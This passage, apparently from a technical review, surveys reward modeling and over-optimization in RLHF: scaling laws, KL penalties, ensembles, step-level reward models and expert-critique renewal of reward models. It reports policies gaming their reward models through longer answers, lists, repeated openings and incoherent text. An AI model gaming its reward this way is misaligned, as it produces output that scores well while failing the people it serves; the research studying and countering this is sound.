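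Reinforcement learning on the expert's verdicts can work well without any written explanations. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a model with 32 billion parameters served as the expert and labeled about 21,800 pairs of short stories. A reward model with 4 billion parameters agreed with the expert on 60.0 percent of new pairs before training. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7 percent, and reinforcement learning on verdicts raised it to 83.2 percent. At all five sizes tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, models that reasoned first predicted the expert's verdicts better than models trained on the same labels to answer immediately.

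This advantage mostly disappeared once the reward models trained a policy. Raychev and colleagues used online direct preference optimization, in which the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the reward model picks one, and the update makes that story more likely relative to the other. They compared the two kinds of reward model in eight combinations of policy size and reward-model size, and in seven the expert gave a higher peak rating to the policy trained with the reward model that answered immediately. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67 percent of comparisons. A reasoning reward model that had stopped training early, at 79.2 percent accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent accuracy.

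Several limitations weaken this result. The immediate-answer models had learned by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning models by reinforcement learning, so the training method may explain part of the difference. The expert was also an immediate-answer model from the same family, and may have shared some of the immediate-answer models' biases. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policies trained with immediate answers in 42, too close to half to favor either group. A high rating from the expert also did not guarantee good fiction. At the peak of one run, 94 percent of the stories began with the same line.

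Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found something similar with a different training algorithm. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter model and the same comparisons. The generative model ranked outputs much better, although it was also trained on human-written explanations, but most of its lead disappeared in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues think the problem lies in turning verdicts into scores. The usual score is the probability the model assigns to "A" when it compares an output with a reference answer. After the model writes out its reasoning, that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it no longer separates a good output from an excellent one.

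One remedy is to have the reward model compare the outputs in a group with one another and score each by its number of wins. This raised the policy's result on the AlpacaEval2 chat benchmark from 35.8 to 41.3 percent, and on the harder ArenaHardV2 from 8.0 to 11.2 percent. The extra comparisons take computing power but no expert time.

A compromise is to write the reasoning first and then have a scalar model read it. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains both parts together, so that the written reasoning best helps the scalar model predict the expert's choices. Without the reasoning, scalar models tended to overfit their training data and did worse on new kinds of data. *RMGAP* (2026), however, tested 24 reward models on how well they handle people's differing preferences and found that scalar models best combined accuracy and consistency. Generative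 models did especially badly on writing. The best of the 24 models picked the right output in only 69.97 percent of pairs.

Reasoning makes a reward model's predictions more accurate for a fixed number of labels, but a developer with a few thousand expert comparisons can't assume that the policy will benefit. It is safer to choose between two reward models by training a policy briefly with each and having the expert compare the results, though this uses some of the budget.

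### Over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs because a reward model is most accurate on outputs like those the expert compared, and training moves the policy's outputs away from those. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the expert and had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked how the expert scored the policies' outputs.

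They measured how far a policy had moved with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. Training changes the probability of each output by some factor, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the outputs the trained policy writes. If every output had become 20 times as likely, the KL divergence would be ln 20, or about 3. Their distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence.

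The expert's score, counted from the starting policy's score, followed one curve for best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here *α* describes how quickly quality rises at first and *β* how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The two methods have different values of both. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

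$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

$$\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad R^* = \beta d^*$$

The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance with best-of-*n* sampling, and at *e* (about 2.7) times the peak distance with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning peak depends heavily on *β*. To take invented numbers, if *α* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.15, the gain peaks at 0.8, at a distance of 5.3. Lowering *β* to 0.10 raises the peak gain to 2.0 and moves it to a distance of 20.

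Gao and colleagues attribute the curve's downturn mainly to outputs unlike any in the training data. For example, if the longer answer was usually the better one in the expert's comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random errors alone would not make the curve turn down. Suppose each score is the true quality plus noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An output that scores 2 points above average is then about 1 point above average in true quality, so choosing higher-scoring outputs still improves quality.

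*β* fell smoothly as reward models got larger. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't help. At 45 minutes per pair of research plans, 2,000 comparisons would take 1,500 hours. Goel and colleagues paid for 225 hours, enough for 300 comparisons.

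### Later tests and theoretical limits

Later work supports the basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same rise and fall across alignment methods and model sizes.

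Larger reward models have also continued to help, even when they are larger than the policy. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at 1,488 Elo points with an immediate-answer reward model of its own size and at 1,719 with one of 14 billion parameters. Both reward models learned from the same labels, so spending more on computing can produce a better policy from a fixed supervision budget.

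The effect of policy size seems less settled. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of different sizes with a reasoning reward model. Their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the 4-billion one after about 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the runs ended at around 460. The results may be compatible, since steps and distance are different measures. But a developer who moves to a larger policy and keeps the old training schedule could easily overshoot the peak.

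Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the number of comparisons. In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They proved that in a simplified model the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of quality among the starting policy's outputs, *K* the KL divergence the policy may use, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The argument for the second term is short. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different outputs, and in this model they say nothing about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant output among those 2*M*, and the best of *N* draws from a normal distribution rises only with the square root of ln *N*.

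The table gives this upper limit for the most favorable case, where *p* is 1 and *K* is large.

| Comparisons | Expert hours at 45 minutes each | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 750 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 75,000 | 4.9 |

The first tenfold increase in expert time raises the limit by 14 percent and the second by 11 percent. If real training behaves like this, most of the achievable improvement comes from the first few thousand comparisons.

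However, the proof leaves out much of what makes reward models useful, because it assumes that each output's quality is independent of every other's. The reward model therefore can't infer that a new research plan is good because it resembles one the expert liked. Comparisons made for one prompt can help with another only through *p*. Aouad and colleagues therefore also tested the formula on real reward models, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the expert and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the square root of the logarithm explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gain. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to *M* or to its square root fitted badly. The close fit from 600 comparisons upward also makes a sharp threshold at 2,000 unlikely.

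They selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model instead of training policies, which avoids some of the ways reinforcement learning goes wrong. They also increased *M* by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, worked out the most reward a policy can gain at a given distance from its starting point. Reinforcement learning usually includes a *KL penalty*, which makes the policy's objective the reward minus *λ* times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where *r* is the output's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. They proved that this policy raises the average reward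 by exactly *λ* times the sum of the KL divergences from the old policy to the new and from the new to the old. Earlier work had only an upper bound that grows with the square root of the divergence.

The same expression shows why a weak penalty is dangerous. If the reward model overrates an output by one point, that output's probability grows by an extra factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$ relative to accurately scored outputs. This factor is 2.7 when *λ* is 1 and 148 when *λ* is 0.2.

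In experiments on summarization and safety, best-of-*n* sampling came close to the theoretical limit at every distance. GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, gained much less reward for the distance they moved the policy. Current training therefore seems to move the policy further from the outputs the expert judged than the improvement requires. A distance measured as safe with best-of-*n* sampling also can't be assumed safe for reinforcement learning.

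### Scoring each step

A *step-level* reward model, also called a process reward model, scores each step of a long output given the ones before it. During reinforcement learning the policy can then receive credit for the sound part of a failed attempt, such as the first nineteen steps of a proof that fails at the twentieth. When a developer only wants to choose among finished solutions, the step scores have to become one number, for instance by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. (This works against long solutions. Ten steps at 98 percent each give 0.82, and forty give 0.45.)

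The best-known evidence for the approach comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to mark each step in model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels chose one of 1,860 attempts at each test problem, and its choice was correct 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training sets, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data and a model as the labeler.

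Labeling each step by hand is slow. Even at 30 seconds per step, 800,000 labels would take about 6,700 hours, whereas a program can check final answers in mathematics without human labor. Later in 2023, Wang and colleagues replaced the human labels with an automatic estimate in *Math-Shepherd*. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score depends on how often the continuations reach the right answer. This requires a known answer, so the method can't score a research plan.

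Interest in using step scores for large reinforcement learning runs fell after January 2025, when DeepSeek listed them among the unsuccessful attempts in its report on the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, human labels didn't scale, and the policy learned to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek still considered step-level reward models useful for ranking finished answers.

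Having the reward model reason through its judgments has since reduced the number of human labels needed. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), Khalifa and colleagues had a model write out checks of each solution, kept the checks whose step verdicts matched the human labels, and fine-tuned a reasoning model on them. This took about 8,000 of Lightman and colleagues' labels, or 1 percent. The fine-tuned model beat conventional step-level models trained on the full set by 8 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 4.5 percent on programming problems. These tests measured how well the model chose among finished answers, so DeepSeek's objection about training still stands. But collecting 8,000 step labels from experts is far more realistic than collecting 800,000, provided the work divides into steps that an expert can judge separately.

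### Remedies that need no new labels

The simplest protection against over-optimization is to stop training before the peak. The benefit varies between runs. In the eight comparisons by Raychev and colleagues, policies trained with immediate-answer reward models lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained with reasoning reward models lost 130. In a separate experiment, a policy trained with a reasoning reward model fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 scored by a policy whose reward model had no access to the expert's labels.

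But the reward model's own score keeps rising after real quality peaks, so an expert has to check whether quality has started to fall. Measuring a win rate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points requires an expert to judge about 400 pairs, which takes 300 hours per check at 45 minutes a pair. The developer can avoid these checks only by fixing the stopping point in advance. The analysis by Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the KL divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it doesn't give a specific limit for a particular reinforcement learning run.

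The KL penalty needs no expert judgments during training, though choosing its strength may. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked much like early stopping. The policy settled closer to the initial model, but the expert's score at any given distance from that model was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

*Ensembles* address the reward model's errors more directly. A developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons and combines their scores, hoping that if one model overrates an output, the others will not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They tried combining the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. In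 best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 outputs, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30 percent over a single reward model. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, which is roughly how often human annotators disagree, the improvement was up to about 75 percent.

When Coste and colleagues used PPO with several reward models, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement between the models reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended up clearly worse.

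Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\lambda \ln\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\lambda}\right)$$

where $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the models' scores and *λ* is again the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose four models score an output 1 and the fifth scores it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the lowest score is −1. With *λ* at 1 the formula gives 0.18. A very large *λ* gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score, so the formula becomes more cautious as the penalty gets weaker. This makes sense, since a weak penalty is what lets errors do the most damage.

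Ensembles have done less well on real human preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used them to select summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those from the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time. Five reward models that shared their pretraining reached 87.3 percent, and five pretrained separately reached 90 percent, but separate pretraining is very expensive for large models. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries. A second judge, not trained on those comparisons, detected more over-optimization.

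Every ensemble member shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 percent in the human data to roughly 50 percent. Summaries doubled in length. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague statement is less likely to be wrong. The ensembles rewarded these changes about as much as single models did.

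Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. If each of *J* reward models has an error with variance *σ*² and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with unrelated errors reduces the error variance from *σ*² to 0.2*σ*². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance only falls to 0.6*σ*², and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5*σ*². Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that a policy trained on the average of *n* reward models approaches the ideal policy as *n* grows, but only if the models' errors cancel out on average. A preference for long answers doesn't cancel out if every model learned it from the same comparisons.

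Disagreement between the models can't reveal a shared error either. If all five overrate lists by one point, their scores are the same as if lists really were one point better and the models were right. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these two cases.

Choosing a better starting model may be the easiest way to improve a reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the model's size and initialization mattered most. It concluded that most earlier projects would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modeling instead of a general one. This takes no additional expert time, because the tuned model has already been trained on earlier judgments.

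Finding an error that all the reward models share requires a judgment from outside them, so the remaining remedies use part of the supervision budget. One is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), this reduced over-optimization, with gains leveling off after three rounds. Another is to label the outputs that optimization is likely to exploit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows that labels on the starting policy's typical outputs can miss rare errors that training later makes common.

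## Renewing a reward model with an expert's written feedback

Every round of retraining a reward model on fresh judgments takes expert time. In May 2026, Ye and Benton tried to get more out of each round by having the expert write a full critique of every output it judged and training the reward model on the text. They measured how much expert effort written feedback can save. Leike and colleagues had proposed something similar in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), arguing that people could give feedback much more efficiently in ordinary language if a model learned to translate it into the rigid format that reward models train on.

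In their method the policy never sees the critiques, unlike in methods where it revises its own attempts. The critiques change the reward model, which then scores tens of thousands of outputs. Training goes as follows:

1. The policy trains against the reward model.
2. Training pauses when the expert's score starts to fall, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. The current policy writes fresh outputs, and the expert writes a critique of each and usually gives it a score.
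4. The developer updates the reward model with this feedback, either by changing its prompt or by fine-tuning it.
5. The policy continues training from where it stopped.

### Short stories and experiment plans

Ye and Benton tested the loop on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 1,000-word stories on topics of one to five words. They used 500 topics for training and 150 for evaluation. Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. They instructed it to write a critique that cited specific details, then give a score from 0 to 100, and to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings.

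In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for an AI alignment project and planned the best first experiment. The plan had to be detailed enough to follow exactly, and the experiment small enough for one researcher to finish in about a week. The proposals, about 300 for training and 60 for testing, came from past participants in two research fellowship programs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the plans on a scale where 50 stood for the work of a median alignment researcher and 100 for that of a world-class one. In both tasks, the reward model and the policy started as the same model.

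Training directly on about 100,000 expert scores raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans, and these gains define the full performance gap. The alternative that required the least expert oversight was to give the untrained reward model the expert's grading instructions and train against its scores. The expert checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps, and Ye and Benton kept the last version before the expert's score fell. This recovered 8 percent of the gap for stories, or about 3 points, and 39 percent for plans, or about 7 points. Untrained Haiku was evidently a far more useful judge of plans than untrained Qwen was of stories.

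Ye and Benton also tried improving the policy's prompt without changing its parameters. They used GEPA, a method in which a language model reads feedback on outputs and rewrites the task instructions. With budgets of hundreds to thousands of expert judgments, this recovered none of the gap for stories and 25 percent of it for plans.

| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: saving in expert judgments | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: saving in expert judgments |
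|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert scores every output | 100% | none | 100% | none |
| Untrained reward model | 8% | expert only monitors | 39% | expert only monitors |
| Rubrics in the reward model's prompt | up to 35% | 50-fold | up to 35% | 30-fold |
| Fine-tuned reward model, small budget | about 80% | up to 20-fold | 100% | 10-fold |
| Fine-tuned reward model, large budget | 100% | 3-fold | 100% | less than 10-fold |

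Each method had only one or two runs per task. Runs with identical data but different random seeds differed noticeably, for instance in when over-optimization began. The difference between 8 and 80 percent is far too large to come from the choice of seed, but a difference of a few percentage points could.

### Putting the feedback in the prompt

The main prompting method used rubrics. A strong model read ten outputs, each with the full gradings from the expert and the reward model, and wrote a rubric to bring the reward model's judgments closer to the expert's. It wrote 20 rubrics for stories and 10 for plans. Ye and Benton measured how well the reward model agreed with the expert under each rubric, and averaged the scores it gave under the best three. To reduce noise further, the reward model graded each story six times and each plan three times. After every 50 training steps, the expert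 scored 100 new outputs. If the expert's average score had fallen by a standard deviation or more, Ye and Benton collected new feedback and wrote new rubrics.

Four rounds of this recovered up to 35 percent of the gap for stories, using about 3,000 expert judgments. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. In later rounds, the reward model gave the policy's stories close to the maximum score even after an update, which left little difference between outputs for the policy to learn from. Ye and Benton think a prompt becomes less able to shift the reward model's judgment once the policy has optimized against it.

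For plans, grading with rubrics did not beat the untrained judge. It recovered about 35 percent of the gap, while the untrained judge recovered 39 percent without rubrics, a difference of less than one point on the 100-point scale. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade. A developer whose reward model is already strong could therefore spend a lot of expert time on rubrics and gain nothing.

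Most of the expert's work in this method went into choosing among rubrics. Each rubric drew on 10 graded outputs, but the selection took 800 graded stories (16 on each of 50 topics) or 960 graded plans. At half an hour per output, an expert would spend 5 hours on the feedback behind a rubric and 400 hours scoring the stories. The same 800 scores can rank any number of rubrics, so trying more of them requires no additional judgments, but a developer with 300 expert hours could not complete the selection. The 50 topics also came from Ye and Benton's evaluation set, which may have helped the rubrics slightly.

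Putting worked examples in the reward model's prompt did worse than using rubrics. A reward model prompted with five of the expert's full gradings could agree well with the expert on fresh outputs, but the policy over-optimized against it sooner. Giving each story topic its own graded examples was more effective and recovered about 35 percent of the gap with around 5,000 judgments. In one such run, the expert's score later dropped sharply because the stories had become extremely long and started switching between languages. For plans, using a separate prompt for each proposal brought no improvement.

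Ye and Benton also tested whether it matters which outputs the expert gives feedback on, comparing random choice with two selection rules. One rule picked the outputs whose ten reward-model grades varied most relative to their average. The other picked those where the reward model's advantage differed most from the expert's, which requires the expert to score every candidate first. Neither rule improved the reward model's agreement with the expert over random choice. Two rubrics written from the same outputs differed from each other more than the selection rules' averages did. The test was narrow, covering only the choice of a few outputs per prompt from a pool of about 100. Selection has worked in other settings, such as the comparison-based training in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026).

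### Fine-tuning on the expert's gradings

Fine-tuning the reward model was much more effective. Ye and Benton first trained it to reproduce the expert's gradings of the starting policy's outputs, including the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score itself. Then they updated it at fixed intervals with gradings of fresh outputs. These reward models resisted over-optimization well enough that the exact interval mattered little, so the expert didn't have to check for it constantly.

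For stories they tried three budgets:

| Budget | Gradings at the start | New gradings per update | Training steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |

With the ultra-light budget and three updates, the expert graded 7,500 stories. This matches the reported 20-fold saving if direct training took about 150,000 scores. At 64 stories per training step, the reward model scored 32,000 stories between updates while the expert graded 1,500, or about one in 21.

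The light budget was three times the size of the ultra-light one but recovered about the same share of the gap. In both cases, Ye and Benton attribute the unrecovered 20 percent mainly to unstable training in later rounds. They kept the reinforcement learning settings fixed to make the experiments comparable, and better settings might have closed some of the remaining gap without more expert work.

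For plans, 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 per update were enough to recover the whole gap, though the later updates may have contributed little. Over-optimization was more sudden with Haiku than with Qwen, and further rounds often did not bring the reward model much closer to the expert.

Even the smallest of these budgets is large for human experts. At half an hour each, 7,500 gradings take 3,750 hours, nearly two years of full-time work. The heavy budget with three updates takes 25,000 hours. Fine-tuning Qwen on a small number of expert gradings lowered its agreement with the expert below where it had been without any training, but training on more gradings for more passes raised it well above that level. Ye and Benton therefore recommend a large first batch, from 1,000 to 10,000 or more gradings.

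Something similar can happen with human critiques. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 12,000 human-written critiques and tested how well they predicted preferences on seven benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 62.9 to 61.4 percent for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and rose from 63.1 to 65.2 percent for Gemma3-12B. Training a small model to imitate written critiques is evidently an unreliable way to teach it the critics' judgment.

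### Why the text matters

To measure how much the written feedback contributed, Ye and Benton trained another reward model on the expert's scores alone. It had as many graded stories as the heavy budget provided, but predicted a score without writing anything. In every round, the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps. Each update brought its scores back into line with the expert's, but they diverged again within a few hundred steps.

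They also tried the reverse, withholding the scores and using context distillation with the expert's critique in the reward model's prompt. The reward model itself produced the score in each training example, based on the critique. With the ultra-light budget, this recovered about 80 percent of the gap, the same as training on the full gradings. This method would suit human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide consistently whether it deserves 61 or 64 points.

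The score-only model lacked the critiques and also couldn't reason before giving a score, so comparing against it doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The lack of reasoning may have mattered, even though the reasoning reward models that Raychev and colleagues tested mostly trained worse policies than immediate-answer ones. Those reasoning models had learned only from the expert's verdicts, so nothing in training required their reasons to resemble the expert's.

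A reward model can often pick the right output for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques by several models with critiques that people had written of the same pairs of outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the people's main points in 26 percent of the cases where its verdict was correct, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model did so in 44 percent. With only two possible verdicts, a model can guess right half the time, and training on verdicts alone rewards the guess along with whatever reasons the model gave. A reward model that has learned the expert's reasons should be more likely to judge an unfamiliar output correctly, which would explain why the critiques made Ye and Benton's reward models more robust.

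### Predicting whether a reward model will help

A developer would like to know whether a reward model is good enough before spending a training run on it. Ye and Benton derive a simple estimate. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes output $y$ for a given prompt, and $R_{\text{exp}}(y)$ the expert's score for it. The expert's average score is the sum of $\pi(y)R_{\text{exp}}(y)$ over all outputs, so a small change in the probabilities changes it by

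$$\Delta J = \sum_y \Delta\pi(y)\,R_{\text{exp}}(y)$$

As an approximation, suppose reinforcement learning changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the reward model, $A_{\text{rm}}$, with a small step size *η*:

$$\Delta\pi(y) \approx \eta\,\pi(y)\,A_{\text{rm}}(y)$$

Putting this into the first equation turns the sum into an average over the policy's outputs:

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{rm}}R_{\text{exp}}] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{rm}}A_{\text{exp}}] = \eta\,\rho\,\sigma_{\text{rm}}\,\sigma_{\text{exp}}$$

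The second step subtracts a constant from the expert's scores to turn them into advantages. This doesn't change the result, because the reward model's advantages average zero. In the last expression, *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of advantages, and the *σ* terms are their standard deviations. A positive correlation therefore predicts that the expert's score will rise.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four stories, which the expert scores at 40, 50, 60 and 70. The reward model scores them at 60, 50, 70 and 80, so it ranks the two weakest in the wrong order. The expert's advantages are −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the reward model's are −5, −15, 5 and 15. The products of the paired advantages average 100, and the correlation is 0.8. With *η* at 0.01, the average expert score rises by 1 point, compared with 1.25 points if the reward model had matched the expert exactly.

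Ye and Benton calculated the correlation separately for each prompt and averaged the results. They used this average to choose among rubrics and to track the reward model's accuracy during training. Among reward models made in similar ways, those with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better policies. But a clean measurement took around 1,000 expert scores, which is why choosing rubrics used so much of the budget.

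The estimate was too optimistic as a forecast. It nearly always predicted improvement, even when the expert's score was falling. In some later rounds of rubric training, the correlation was positive but the policy still got worse.

One weakness is the assumption that training changes each output's probability separately. All outputs depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one slightly longer story can make every story longer. Ye and Benton also calculated a version from the actual gradients, which doesn't need this assumption, but it was inaccurate too. At around step 560 of one run, the expert's score dropped much more than this version predicted.

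They suspect the cause is that quality improves gradually but can fall by many points within a few steps if the policy starts to ramble, hallucinate or write incoherently. While such a failure is still rare in current outputs, the correlation measured on them is barely affected by it, even if the reward model favors it. The estimate is therefore better for rejecting a bad reward model than for deciding how long to train against a good one, and the expert still has to check new outputs from time to time.

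### Keeping old judgments and restarting the policy

Once the reward model has been renewed, training can continue from the latest policy or restart from the original model. Ye and Benton normally continued from the latest policy, but they found that over-optimization was hard to reverse. They also tested restarting from the original Qwen3-8B and training it against the fine-tuned reward models from different rounds. The reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap. The first-round model, which had been trained only on the starting policy's stories, did not, even though all of the reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like those. The later models had also been trained on more gradings in total, so the test doesn't isolate the value of fresh ones. But it does show that a renewed reward model can be reused for a new run, which takes computing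 power but no additional training feedback from the expert.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi examined the same choice with ordinary comparisons in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter reward model compared pairs of outputs for 1,000 prompts in place of human raters. Restarting the policy from its original version every round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Averaging the old and new parameters helped in most runs but did not fix the worst ones.

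Wolf and colleagues also found that training the reward model on the comparisons from every round gave better results than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample from all batches. Keeping every comparison makes each update slower, but this adds little to the costs of a developer whose main expense is expert time. The models were small, with 410 million parameters for the policy and at most 160 million for the reward model. Some over-optimization remained after four rounds under every approach.

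A larger experiment suggests that a policy can keep finding new errors to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to patients in mental health conversations. Their reward model had learned from about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations. Over 200 steps, the reward model's scores kept rising, while the policy's result on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60 percent of the policy's replies began with "Okay".

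Baldo and colleagues then built about 15,000 new pairs of replies and retrained the reward model with them. In each pair, the worse reply showed one of the exploited habits and the better reply showed none. When they trained a policy against the retrained model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy mostly exploited different habits. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5 percent before retraining to 78.6 percent after.

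This is weaker evidence against renewal than it first appears, because no psychologist judged the new pairs. The better reply in each pair was one the old reward model had scored highly, so any error that model made outside the listed habits could carry over. The reward model was also updated only once, whereas Ye and Benton needed at least two rounds before a reward model could support a full run from the start.

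Baldo and colleagues got better results by correcting the reward model's scores during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent outputs and can describe one new habit that the reward model seems to favor, which is added to a list. A second model checks every output for the listed habits, and the output loses 0.5 points for each one it finds. With this correction, the policy finished at 3.80 instead of 3.37 on the counseling benchmark and, on a different scale, at 60.5 instead of 54.8 in creative writing. The method takes no expert time during training, but it can only correct faults that a language model recognizes as faults.

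Removing people from the process altogether seems to work less well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a project in which reward signals the model generated itself often failed to produce a reliable judge. The survey concludes that human preference data is still necessary. It also warns that a policy and a reward model that keep adapting to each other can end up in a pattern of exploitation that is harder to notice.

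### Critiques from people

Nobody seems to have repeated Ye and Benton's experiments with human experts yet. Their expert, Opus, has the advantage over people that it never tires and writes every critique to the same plan. In the second task, the expert and the reward model were also both Claude models, which may have made it easier for Haiku to learn Opus's standards than a person's. The full recovery with 10 times fewer judgments could therefore be hard to match with human critics.

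The nearest evidence with human critiques comes from two projects that used them to train general reward models. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a public collection of comparisons with written critiques. Their reward model compares two outputs, writes a critique and gives a verdict. It earns 1 point for the right verdict and a bonus if its critique makes the same main points as the human one. Adding the bonus raised its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. (The paper gives 64.8, which doesn't match its seven individual scores.)

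The effect on a policy was larger. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each reward model for 100 steps and had four other models judge the results. The policy trained with the critique-trained reward model won 52 percent of comparisons, lost 39 percent, and tied the rest.

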